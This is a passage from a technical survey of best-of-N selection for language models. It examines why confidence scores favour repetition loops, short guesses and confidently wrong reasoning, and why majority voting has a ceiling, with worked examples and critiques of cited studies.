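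Zhang and colleagues put the probability of all continuations beyond the turning point at under 0.5%. That is about the rate in the invented example, where one sample in 200 was degenerate and accuracy peaked at N = 7. But the rate varies by prompt. For some prompts nearly all samples fell below the turning point, and for others nearly half could lie above it. On prompts of the second kind, choosing by confidence would become unreliable with only a few samples.

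The experiment is still the clearest direct demonstration of the rise and fall, but it is small. Each point on the curve averages five continuations, and the workers judged how good the text was, not whether an answer was right. GPT-2 was also not trained to answer questions.

### Why repetition scores well

A loop gets high scores because the more often a model has repeated some text, the higher the probability it gives to repeating it again. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe this as a catalyst in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* If the first copy of a passage has an average log-probability of $\ell$ and later copies have log-probabilities near zero, then $m$ copies have an average of about $\ell/m$. As $m$ grows, this average approaches zero however improbable the first copy was.

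Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, studied language models trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids. They wrote each sequence twice in a row and measured how well the models predicted it. For ESM2, a model that predicts a hidden amino acid from those on both sides, perplexity fell to about 1, its lowest possible value. The same happened with random sequences that correspond to no real protein.

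ESM2 was taking its prediction from the matching position in the other copy. When Kantroo and colleagues hid that position too, ESM2 became uncertain again, but hiding a different position did not have this effect. When they replaced the matching amino acid with an unsuitable one, ESM2 usually predicted the unsuitable one.

A model that writes from left to right, as chatbots do, has no earlier copy to refer to while it writes the first one. The perplexity of one such protein model fell sharply when the sequence was doubled, but not to 1. The effect also depends on the model's design. ESM2 is a transformer, like most chatbots. A protein model with a different design, called Mamba, became more certain only gradually as a short sequence was repeated, even up to 32 copies.

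Pipis and colleagues measured how often reasoning models (models trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering) loop on problems from AIME, a high-school math contest. They counted an output as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the smallest DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen model looped in 76% of its outputs, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. The 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3, which learned from the outputs of QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its outputs, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B.

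Hard problems made it worse. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

Their explanation also applies to confidence scores. Suppose that at some step the training data make progress 70% of the time and repeat earlier work 30% of the time, and that the model can't tell which of five possible next steps is correct. Training for maximum likelihood then spreads the 70% evenly over the five, giving each 14%. Repeating earlier work keeps its 30%, which makes it the most probable single choice. A score based on token probabilities will favor a sample that makes this choice over one that takes the correct step.

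Loops largely disappear at the higher temperatures people generally use when drawing many samples. Kang and colleagues sampled at 0.6, and Huang and colleagues at 1.0. But a loop needs to appear in only one sample to be chosen for its average log-probability.

Tokens just before a loop are less predictable than those inside it. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that uncertain tokens such as "But" and "Wait" are especially common just before a reasoning model starts repeating whole statements. Averaging over thousands of loop tokens hides that uncertainty. DeepConf's lowest-window score might detect it if the uncertain stretch is long enough to affect a 2,048-token window. DeepConf's other option, the average over the last 2,048 tokens, would cover only repetition if the loop ran that long.

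### Short answers that skip the reasoning

Huang and colleagues tested selection by total log-probability on seven models: Phi3-Mini, Phi3-Small, Phi3-Medium, Phi3.5-Mini, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The six tasks were the math sets GSM8K and MATH, the true-or-false logic problems in ProntoQA, and three multiple-choice tests in college biology, physics and chemistry. They tested an eighth model, tuned for the number puzzle Game of 24, only on that puzzle.

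The experiments used up to 256 questions from each of the six main tasks, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and a limit of 512 tokens. The prompt included a worked example to encourage step-by-step reasoning. Results for smaller values of N used subsets of the 50 samples, and everything was repeated with 10 random seeds.

Selection did better than a single random sample for every pairing of model and task, but it beat greedy decoding less consistently. Each model improved on greedy decoding in at least one task, and each task had at least one model that improved, but selection may not have helped in many of the other pairings. In most cases, accuracy and log-probability stopped rising at around 10 or 20 samples.

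In some cases accuracy fell as N grew, and Huang and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that some models, such as Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, were poor at the task, so their probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. The second is that the rule picked short responses, as it did with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on GSM8K. These had higher log-probabilities but left out the reasoning the model needed to get the answer right.

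Even an unlikely guess can have a higher total log-probability than a worked solution. Suppose a generator skips the reasoning in 1% of its samples, and in 1% of those it gives a particular wrong number. That output's log-probability is log 0.01 + log 0.01, or −9.2. A 150-token solution can match it only if its tokens have an average probability of about 94% (a log-probability of −0.061 each). Few solutions in ordinary language are that predictable. The chance that at least one sample skips the reasoning is 39% at N = 50 and over 99% at N = 500.

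Huang and colleagues also tried average log-probability, and the gains over greedy decoding were generally larger, as were the gains from majority vote. This suggests that the length penalty reduced accuracy in their experiment, but 50 samples are too few to show how average log-probability performs with more samples, since they will usually miss an output that occurs once in 200. The limit of 512 tokens also kept any loop fairly short.

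With reasoning models, choosing a short output can work well. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that the wrong outputs of most such models were significantly longer than the right ones. Choosing the shortest response consistently beat choosing the longest and typically beat choosing at random, although majority vote often did best. In *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025), choosing the shortest of five solutions matched majority vote on contest math. Longer solutions contained more expressions of uncertainty than shorter ones to the same problem, even when both were correct.

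A short output from a reasoning model usually still contains reasoning and often avoids pointless rechecking, so it is very different from a number with no working. The result for the shortest of five outputs, which is a fairly ordinary output, also may not carry over to the shortest of 1,000, which could easily be a guess or an output that stopped too early.

Output length can be a strong signal of whether an answer is right, even in models without special training in reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models on MATH-500 and measured how well length separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.838 to 0.929, averaging 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. But of the signals studied, length carried over least well from one set of questions to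 another. Some of the separation may also come from easy problems getting shorter answers that are more often right, and this difference between problems doesn't help in choosing among answers to one question.

### Outputs with no answer, and why self-certainty may treat them differently

Some samples contain no final answer that software can extract. Kang and colleagues attribute many of these to repetition, stopping early, or very long reasoning that ignores the instructions. In 64 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on fairly hard MATH problems, negative perplexity gave disproportionately high scores to outputs with no answer. Self-certainty gave these outputs lower scores than it gave correct answers.

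On the easiest MATH problems, under 2% of outputs had no answer. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that the model leaves out the answer mainly when a problem is too hard for it. If so, average log-probability is least reliable on hard problems, where a good way of choosing answers would help most.

The reason for the difference isn't obvious from the formula, since a model in a loop is very sure of its next token. It helps to go back to the numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities. Write $z_j$ for the number that the generator computes for token $j$. At one position, self-certainty equals

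$$\log\sum_{j=1}^{V}e^{z_j}-\frac1V\sum_{j=1}^{V}z_j-\log V.$$

When one token's logit is far above the rest, the first term is close to that logit, so self-certainty mostly measures how far the top logit is above the average for the whole vocabulary. The top token's log-probability depends instead on how far its logit is above the next-highest logits.

This example uses an invented vocabulary of 1,000 tokens to show the difference. In each row, the generator writes the top token, and all but the top two tokens have a value of 0.

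| Position | Top number | Second number | Log-prob. of top token | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 12 | 0 | −0.006 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary reasoning, two plausible words | 14 | 13 | −0.31 | 7.4 |
| Loop with a higher top number | 16 | 0 | −0.0001 | 9.1 |

The first loop scores higher than ordinary reasoning on log-probability but lower on self-certainty. The second loop scores higher on both. So self-certainty can give a loop a low score, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. The result depends on the probabilities a particular model produces when it repeats itself. Kang and colleagues' plots are evidence only about one 8-billion-parameter model on math problems.

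The evidence from reasoning models is thin. Kang and colleagues ran one trial with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on MATH problems of medium difficulty. Choosing by self-certainty gave 83.3% accuracy with 4 samples, 83.7% with 16 and 84.1% with 64, a gain of less than one point. Majority vote rose from 83.6% to 87.6% over the same range. Taking the first answer that the software could extract gave about 81%. The trial didn't test whether self-certainty is independent of output length on such a model.

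Mallappa found that output length explains most of DeepConf's small advantage. DeepConf's score is closely related to self-certainty, so this is a reason to doubt that self-certainty ignores length. If wrong outputs from reasoning models do tend to be longer, a score that ignored length would also discard useful information.

### What the usual repairs leave unrepaired

Stahlberg and Byrne repeated their exact search with each translation's total score divided by its number of tokens, on the 48% of sentences for which the search was fast enough. BLEU rose from 27.2 to 36.4, and the translations were roughly the right length. Ordinary beam search without the division still scored slightly higher, at 37.0.

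Length normalization, which divides an output's log-probability by its length, doesn't penalize bad outputs of normal length. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a translation model that copies its input once in a billion times. The copy is about as long as a proper translation, so dividing by length doesn't lower its rank. Nor does it help with Zhang and colleagues' continuations, which are all 30 tokens long. When outputs differ greatly in length, normalization can make selection worse by giving a repetitive loop the highest score.

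Stahlberg's survey lists compromises between the total and the average. One divides the total by roughly the length raised to a power $\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0$ gives the total and $\alpha = 1$ gives roughly the average. In the example with 20 and 200 tokens, the winner changes when $\alpha$ is slightly above 0.5. Another adds a fixed reward for every token, and the winner changes at a reward of 0.078. Any reward above 0.001 would also make the looping sample's score rise with every repeated token. Stahlberg and Byrne warn that without retuning, such corrections often work only for one beam size. They could well need retuning for each number of samples too.

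When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the top-scoring translations were then between 0.3 and 0.5 times its length. The requirement excluded empty translations, but short ones still tended to score highest. A minimum length also doesn't exclude outputs that loop, because they can repeat the same text until they are long enough.

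Fixing the exact length worked much better. When Stahlberg and Byrne constrained the search to the length of the human translation, BLEU reached 37.9, higher than with beam search. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable translation of a given length was nearly always fluent if the length allowed a full sentence. But they could feasibly search only up to 12 tokens, and nobody knows in advance how long the correct solution to a math problem should be.

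Discarding outputs with no answer is easy and clearly worth doing, but it lets through any guess in the right format. Kang and colleagues removed outputs with no extractable answer before comparing scores on LiveBench-Math, yet accuracy still leveled off or fell after N = 16 for every score except self-certainty. Missing answers can't have caused that, so the scores must also have favored wrong answers that looked normal. Essays and other free-form text may have no final answer to check for.

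A trained filter can catch more. Yoshida and colleagues used a classifier to steer beam search away from bad kinds of output, and human raters preferred the results to ordinary beam search. But the classifier is an external check, which confidence selection was supposed to make unnecessary.

Zhang and colleagues also tried rejecting outputs that are too probable. They threw away every sample with a log-probability above −58.09 and favored the more probable ones among the rest. This method did worse than every other way of generating text they tested.

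They suggest two reasons. The first is that a single cutoff removes almost nothing for some prompts and nearly half of the samples for others, where the remaining text is of lower quality. The second is that probability leaves out part of what makes text good. When they compared continuations with equal log-probabilities, raters preferred those sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to those sampled without adjustment.

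A separate cutoff for each prompt would deal with the first problem. As the number of samples grew, the chosen output would approach that prompt's turning point and stay there. But Zhang and colleagues needed human ratings to find even one turning point, and anyone who can get ratings for every prompt could use them to choose the answer directly.

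## Hard questions on which wrong reasoning scores higher than right reasoning

Confidence selection can return a wrong answer even after a filter removes every empty, looping and unfinished output, because complete, well-written reasoning can be wrong and still receive high confidence. A token's probability measures how predictable the token is from the preceding text, so steps that follow from an early false step are as predictable as steps in sound reasoning.

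Kong and colleagues give an example from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. The task is to find the longest downward path without a repeated number in a tree that has a number at each node. Qwen3-Next-80B solved it in only 4 of 128 attempts. A wrong attempt with high average confidence walked down from the root and stopped as soon as a number repeated.

Suppose an invented branch reads 1, 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 from the top. The wrong program stops at the second 1 and finds only the path 1, 2. The longest valid path is 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, which starts one node lower. Once the model has written down the stopping rule, though, the code that implements it is easy to predict. The correct attempt spent its first 2,048 tokens working out where a path could start, and its confidence over that stretch was about half that of the wrong attempt (5.56 against 11.27).

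A false step also lowers the score only once. Suppose a wrong solution has 100 tokens, with probability 0.2 for the single token that makes the false step and 0.98 for each of the others. A correct solution has 200 tokens, with probability 0.5 for each of ten tokens that are real choices and 0.98 for each of the others. The wrong solution has the higher total log-probability (−3.6 against −10.8) and the higher average (−0.036 against −0.054).

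On a hard question, the generator may be likely to write a false step. If it gets the question right 5% of the time, it will most likely make one of its usual mistakes. Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that training a model to increase its self-certainty made it more confident in both correct and wrong programs.

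### The reversal on hard programming problems

Kong and colleagues measured confidence in programs written by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They applied DeepConf's confidence formula to the five most probable tokens at each position and averaged the results over the whole output. Correct programs had higher mean confidence across all the LiveCodeBench problems, but on problems the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong programs averaged 9.03 and correct ones 8.79.

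The wrong programs were also more likely to have extremely high scores, which probably does more damage than the gap between the means.

Kong and colleagues measured ranking by AUROC, the chance that a random correct sample scores higher than a random wrong one. On the hard problems, AUROC was 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.50) and 0.50 for Qwen3-Next-80B. The ranking was therefore slightly backwards for the first model and uninformative for the second. Kong and colleagues say that confidence methods "catastrophically break down" on complex tasks, which is too strong for an AUROC near 0.5. But choosing the top scorer can still do worse than choosing at random, because the wrong programs' scores have a heavier tail.

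The paper doesn't say whether it compared correct and wrong samples only within the same problem. If it pooled samples across problems, the ranking within a single hard problem could be worse than these figures suggest.

Low accuracy alone doesn't predict the reversal. The weakest model Kong and colleagues tested on LiveCodeBench, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, had a single-sample accuracy of 47.8%. Choosing the sample with the highest average confidence out of 64 raised this to 54.9%. The same rule lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 65.7% to 64.5%. On HMMT, a contest with 30 hard math problems, it lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 76.5% to 68.0%.

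### Early commitment and the consilience score

Kong and colleagues attribute the reversal to early commitment. They argue that a model that understands a hard problem should find several ways to start, which spreads its probability over more tokens and lowers its confidence. High confidence at the start suggests that the model has settled on one approach without considering others. It is a good sign at the end, when a long chain of reasoning supports the conclusion.

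Their *consilience* score rewards reasoning that starts unsure and ends sure:

$$S=C_{\text{final}}-\alpha\,C_{\text{initial}}$$

$C_{\text{initial}}$ and $C_{\text{final}}$ are the average confidence over an early and a late stretch of the output, each either 20% of the output's length or 2,048 tokens. The early stretch starts after the first 5% of tokens, because those tokens have nearly the same confidence in every sample. The preferred version scores the reasoning without the final answer, which mostly restates a conclusion the model has already reached. The multiplier $\alpha$ is 3.

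Kong and colleagues say the multiplier has to be above 1 because confidence naturally rises over an output. The multiplier also makes the early part of the output count for much more than the late part, as some invented values show.

| Pattern | Early confidence | Late confidence | Score with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, then sure | 8 | 12 | **−12** |
| Unsure throughout | 8 | 10 | −14 |
| Sure throughout | 10 | 12 | −18 |
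| Sure, then unsure | 10 | 10 | −20 |

With the values in the table, reasoning that is unsure throughout outranks reasoning that is sure throughout at any multiplier above 1. Kong and colleagues call the unsure pattern "total confusion" and warn that the score starts to select it when the multiplier is too large. If no sample goes from unsure to sure, the score may select one that is unsure throughout.

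On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, consilience had an AUROC of 0.61 for Qwen3-Next-80B and 0.62 for GPT-OSS-120B. That is clearly better than average confidence, but a wrong sample still outscores a correct one nearly four times in ten. Mallappa found that DeepConf's weakest-window score ranked samples about equally well on ordinary math problems.

Kong and colleagues also tested, problem by problem, whether confidence rises more during correct attempts than during wrong ones. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, it rose more during correct attempts for both models, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. The evidence from hard GPQA questions was borderline, and only seven HMMT problems were hard enough to include.

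To see where the score helps, they divided the LiveCodeBench problems into three equal groups by single-sample accuracy.

| Model | Rule | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Average confidence | 99.9% | 58.1% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Consilience | 99.9% | **70.3%** | **8.1%** |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Average confidence | **100.0%** | 74.9% | 13.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Consilience | 99.1% | **88.6%** | **17.2%** |

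The table has no row for single-sample accuracy, but the overall figures set a lower limit on it for the medium and hard problems. Qwen's single-sample accuracy was about 55% over all three groups, so even if it was 100% on the easy problems, it must have averaged at least 32% on the medium and hard ones. On those, average confidence scored 31% and consilience 39%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the lower limit is about 48%, and average confidence scored about 44% and consilience about 53%. So on these problems, average confidence did worse than a random pick and consilience did better.

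Gains are largest on medium problems, at 12 to 14 points, compared with about 4 on hard ones. This is probably because many hard problems have few or no correct samples for any rule to select.

### How far the consilience results can be trusted

Kong and colleagues chose the multiplier, the 20% stretches and the skipped 5% using Qwen's LiveCodeBench samples, then kept them fixed for everything else. Qwen's rows in the table therefore come from the tuning data. GPT-OSS-120B's rows are a fairer test, although they cover the same problems.

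The fixed settings also fall well short of settings tuned for each data set, though tuning requires problems with known answers. Kong and colleagues say the fixed settings capture 72–78% of the gain from tuning, but the accuracies they report imply 31–65%. For GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, the fixed settings raised accuracy from 80.2% to 81.3%, while tuned settings raised it to 83.7%.

Whether consilience helps can depend on how much of the output it scores. With 20% stretches, it gave GPT-OSS-120B an accuracy of 69.7% on LiveCodeBench when it scored only the reasoning, but 62.2% when it scored the whole output, which is below single-sample accuracy.

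Better support comes from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches that are very different from programming problems. On 2,000 of these questions, GPT-OSS-20B answered 25.9% correctly with a single sample. With eight samples per question, DeepConf reached 26.7% and consilience 30.1%. Kong and colleagues also report that consilience holds up better than average confidence as the number of samples grows.

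A penalty on early confidence might work partly by favoring outputs of a certain length. In the example about the tree, the correct attempt reasoned for thousands of tokens, while the wrong one started writing code early. The published comparisons can't rule out this explanation because they don't test the penalty against a rule that chooses by length.

### Scores calculated with the links between steps broken

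If confidence mainly reflects how predictable each step is, whether the steps fit together should have little effect on it. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Reasoning or Fluency?* on ten sampled answers per question from each of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Before calculating confidence, they disrupted the reasoning but kept the final answers the same, so the disruption could affect only which of the ten was chosen.

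They disrupted it in several ways. In one test, they scored each step with the question visible but the earlier steps hidden, and in a harsher version they hid the question too. In another, they shuffled the sentences. They also had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model too small to follow complex reasoning, calculate the scores. For Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each step separately and tried scoring only the beginning of each output.

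The table gives accuracy when self-certainty chose the answer, averaged over the three models. LogiQA and AR-LSAT are sets of multiple-choice logic questions.

| Benchmark | Original reasoning | Sentences shuffled | Scored by the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.5% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.4% | 38.1% | 37.7% |
| GSM8K | 90.3% | 87.9% | 88.3% |
| LogiQA | 52.6% | 52.2% | 51.3% |
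| AR-LSAT | 46.1% | 45.8% | 41.5% |
| Average | 58.6% | 57.3% | 56.2% |

Shuffling the sentences lost 1.3 points on average, and using the small model lost 2.3. With average log-probability or negative entropy as the score, the losses were between 0.9 and 1.5 points. These losses are small for such severe damage, though slightly larger than the "less than 1%" that Kim and Kim report.

The results for hidden steps are harder to use because the paper reports them inconsistently. In the text, hiding the earlier steps raised Qwen's average accuracy by 0.75 points and lowered Phi's by 6.9, but in the accompanying table it lowered Qwen's by 1.8 and Phi's by 0.2. The table also lists Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K as 36%, while the appendix lists it as 96%. The shuffling and small-model figures above come from the detailed results, which agree with one another.

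Rewording the steps lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. But Qwen was choosing among answers to MATH-500, where its accuracy was already above 95%, so worse choices could hardly have lowered it much.

Kim and Kim conclude that confidence scores mostly capture local fluency, or how natural each step sounds by itself. Their experiments support the narrower claim that, with ten samples, choosing by confidence works about as well when the score can't reflect how the steps fit together. Such a score would therefore do little to penalize a solution that builds neatly on a false premise.

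It is less clear whether the useful part of the score is fluency, because shuffling an output's sentences leaves other properties unchanged. One is length, which Mallappa found explained most of DeepConf's small advantage. Another is any error that is visible within a single step, such as "17 × 6 = 112", which is improbable whatever came before it.

Accuracy could also stay nearly constant because choosing by confidence adds little to it. Kim and Kim give the accuracy of a random pick only for Phi on GPQA-Diamond, where it was 23.9%. Self-certainty reached 29.3% with the original reasoning and 26.8% with shuffled sentences, so shuffling removed almost half of the gain, although the difference is five answers out of 198. Scoring by the small model raised accuracy to 31.3%. Without the same baseline for the other models and benchmarks, it is hard to know how much gain shuffling could have removed.

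They also tried to remove the fluency component by scoring each sample with its steps hidden and subtracting half of that score from its ordinary score. They report in the text that this improved selection, but in the detailed results for undamaged reasoning, it did slightly worse than plain self-certainty on all five benchmarks, averaging 57.9% against 58.6%. If fluency were only hiding a better signal, subtracting it should have helped.

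### Whether high early confidence is a good sign

In Kim and Kim's tests, scoring only the beginning of an output worked about as well as scoring all of it. Otth, Hübotter and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to select answers in *Maximizing Prefix-Confidence at Test-Time Efficiently Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They sampled several 32-token openings, kept the one with the highest total log-probability, and had the model finish only that one. The openings are all the same length, so the score can't favor short or long ones.

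This rewards the early confidence that consilience penalizes, yet it helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on contest problems.

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 84.6% | 73.6% | 55.0% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Most confident of 16 openings | 85.1% | 73.4% | 58.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Choosing among 16 complete answers by total log-probability scored an average of 42.2% over the five sets, compared with 47.3% for no selection. Otth and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in answer length.

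*Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) found that reasoning that led to a correct answer had higher self-certainty from the earliest steps. This could be because easy questions get both confident early steps and correct answers. By contrast, *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) gives more weight in a vote to answers whose confidence rises during the reasoning.

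Kong and colleagues try to reconcile their result with that of Otth and colleagues by arguing that high early confidence is reliable on easy problems but a warning sign on hard ones. The numbers don't fit this explanation well, since the gains from confident openings were largest on AIME, the hardest of the five sets, and absent on MATH500. Kong and colleagues' own results on easy problems don't show that early confidence is useful either, because almost any choice there was correct.

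The AIME gains are also small in absolute terms. Each year's set has 30 problems, so the method solved two more from 2024 and one more from 2025.

A better explanation may be that the two methods score different text. In Otth and colleagues' printed example, the first 32 tokens mostly restate the question. Consilience skips the first 5% of the reasoning, so it never scores those tokens if the reasoning is longer than 640 tokens. A model could restate a question with high confidence and then start solving it with low confidence, and both methods would favor that sample.

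Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured directly whether a model had settled on an answer, which neither of the previous methods does. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, they cut off each chain of reasoning at eleven evenly spaced points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how often these forced answers matched the final one. They called the reasoning prematurely confident if agreement was high from the start instead of rising gradually.

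Another model, o3-mini, checked the reasoning of two 32-billion-parameter models for flaws. On CSQA, a set of commonsense questions, prematurely confident reasoning averaged 0.47 flaws per sample, compared with 0.17 for the rest. The gap was proportionally much smaller on GPQA (2.78 compared with 2.50) and on MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems (1.14 compared with 1.05). On CSQA, a gap remained among correct answers alone.

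These flaws are in the reasoning and don't always come with wrong answers. On MuSR, 67.2% of the correctly answered samples contained at least one flaw, and 18.7% of the wrongly answered ones contained none. The automated checker may also make mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which idea a man named James would dislike. The model reasons that he would favor option D and chooses option A. Gai and colleagues count this as the model contradicting its own reasoning, but rejecting an idea that James would favor is consistent with the question.

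Models often commit to an answer early. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that agents' decisions typically became fixed about halfway through their reasoning, and earlier in short chains. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found early commitment when they gave models a hint containing the correct answer or trained them with a flawed reward. With the hint, the models committed to the right answer, and doing so early indicated that they had skipped the reasoning. That result is little evidence about whether early answers are correct when there is no hint.

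Gai and colleagues show that early commitment can hurt accuracy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Rewarding the model for gaining confidence gradually raised its accuracy on a hard version from 19.1% to 61.1%. Part of the gain came from partial credit for wrong attempts that passed through the right answer, but penalizing early commitment in correct attempts alone still added 24 points. The training used an answer key, and they didn't test whether early commitment is a useful signal for choosing among finished samples.

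Their results also suggest that difficulty has a more complicated effect than Kong and colleagues assumed in their reconciliation. As Countdown problems got harder, the advantage of gradual confidence grew, then shrank on the hardest versions, where the model failed either way. Consilience also helped most on problems of medium difficulty. *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026) found that weighting votes by confidence helped most when the vote was close, and that scores from the first part of each output gave about half the benefit. That approach rewards early confidence on contested questions, whereas consilience would penalize it.

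A rule that rewarded early confidence on some questions and penalized it on others would also need an estimate of each question's difficulty. Kong and colleagues sorted problems by how often the model solved them, which requires an answer key. Confidence is a poor substitute for this solve rate. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that scores based on token probabilities tracked difficulty less well than other signals did. On HARP, a set of contest math problems, solution length was the best signal.

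## Wrong answers that most samples share, and the limits of voting

Majority voting is the usual protection against a single overconfident sample. In the earlier example, one output in 200 was degenerate, and a single one was enough to win under selection by confidence. A vote among 1,024 samples would include about five degenerate ones and about 512 correct ones, so the correct answer would win easily as long as the ordinary wrong answers differed from one another. Voting fails when enough samples share the same wrong answer to make it the most common.

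### Why extra votes can lower accuracy

Suppose a generator reaches final answer $a$ with probability $p(a)$. Let $a^*$ be the answer mode and $\delta$ its lead in probability over the runner-up. By the law of large numbers, every answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as $N$ grows. Once every share is less than $\delta/2$ from its probability, $a^*$ wins the vote, and the chance of this approaches 1. The vote's accuracy on this question therefore approaches 1 if $a^*$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Coverage is $1-(1-p_c)^N$, where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct answer, so it approaches 1 in both cases unless $p_c = 0$.

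For example, suppose the correct answer to a hard question has probability 0.4 and one wrong answer has probability 0.5. The remaining 0.1 is spread over answers so rare that none appears twice. On an easy question, the correct answer has probability 0.7 and a single wrong answer has 0.3.

| Samples (N) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question, coverage | 40% | 87% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
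| Hard question, vote | 40% | 41% | 34% | 20% | 4.5% | 0.04% |
| Easy question, vote | 70% | 78% | 95% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| Average vote accuracy | 55% | 60% | **64%** | 60% | 52% | 50% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of question, accuracy would rise to 64% and then fall to 50%, which is worse than a single sample. Accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly because the correct answer has a large lead, while accuracy on the hard ones falls slowly because the wrong answer's lead is small. Chen, Davis and colleagues had already given this explanation in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024). They found that voting accuracy can rise and then fall with the number of calls because benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, according to *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026).

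With unlimited samples, voting accuracy on a benchmark equals the share of questions for which the model's most probable answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling.

They also advise drawing only about as many samples as there are "effective answers", $1/\sum_a p(a)^2$, since the vote should have settled by then. That rule isn't safe, because how quickly a vote settles depends on how far the top answer leads the runner-up. The hard question has about 2.4 effective answers, but its vote is still far from settled at N = 64. If the correct answer had probability 0.5 and the leading wrong answer 0.4, instead of the reverse, voting would be right 57% of the time with 4 samples, 80% with 64 and 95% with 256. Stopping after a few samples would lose most of that gain.

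### How low the ceiling is in practice

Bay and Yearick measured the ceiling using two public collections of samples. One has 256 samples from a small Llama model for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. The other, which Brown and colleagues released, has 10,000 samples per problem.

| Generator and benchmark | Single sample | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
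| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 93% | 97% | 100% |

On MATH-500, voting plateaued by about N = 64. It helped a lot, even though the generator was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the problems that voting solved were ones the generator usually got wrong, but its errors were scattered enough that the correct answer still got the most votes.

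Separate samples from one generator are independent once the question and settings are fixed, so the ceiling on voting doesn't come from one sample's mistakes influencing another's. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs on MATH-500 and found that the success rate on a given problem barely changed from run to run. They attribute a correlation of about 0.0007 to the run. Independent samples can still agree on a wrong answer, just as independent tosses of a biased coin mostly land the same way.

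For a panel of different models, *Odds Law* (2026) treats the voters as independent apart from a shared hidden factor, such as common training or a common blind spot. With two possible answers, the error rate of a large panel approaches the probability that this factor pushes individual accuracy below one half. If the factor only adds noise and never pushes accuracy that low, the panel's vote still converges on the correct answer, but more slowly. When one generator produces all the samples, the shared factor is the question itself.

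Voting can lower accuracy on most questions while raising it overall. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond from two small models without special training in reasoning. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

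The two results are consistent because voting can lower accuracy on a question only to zero. A question that the generator answered correctly 5% of the time can lose at most 5 points, while one whose most common answer is correct can gain much more. The largest gains were 66 and 70 points. Voting therefore lowers accuracy on many questions, but mostly by a little, so the headline figure overstates the harm.

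Strong agreement was also a poor sign of correctness. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the vote was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama, barely better than guessing among four options. Llama did worse on these questions than on those where its samples agreed least.

With newer reasoning models, a better selection rule can recover fewer correct answers. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open models on 150 contest math questions with 16 samples each. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the samples in only 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), so no rule for choosing among those samples could have found it in the other 57%.

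### Where shared wrong answers come from

A model trained on human writing can learn popular mistakes. TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, tests whether models repeat them, with questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception.

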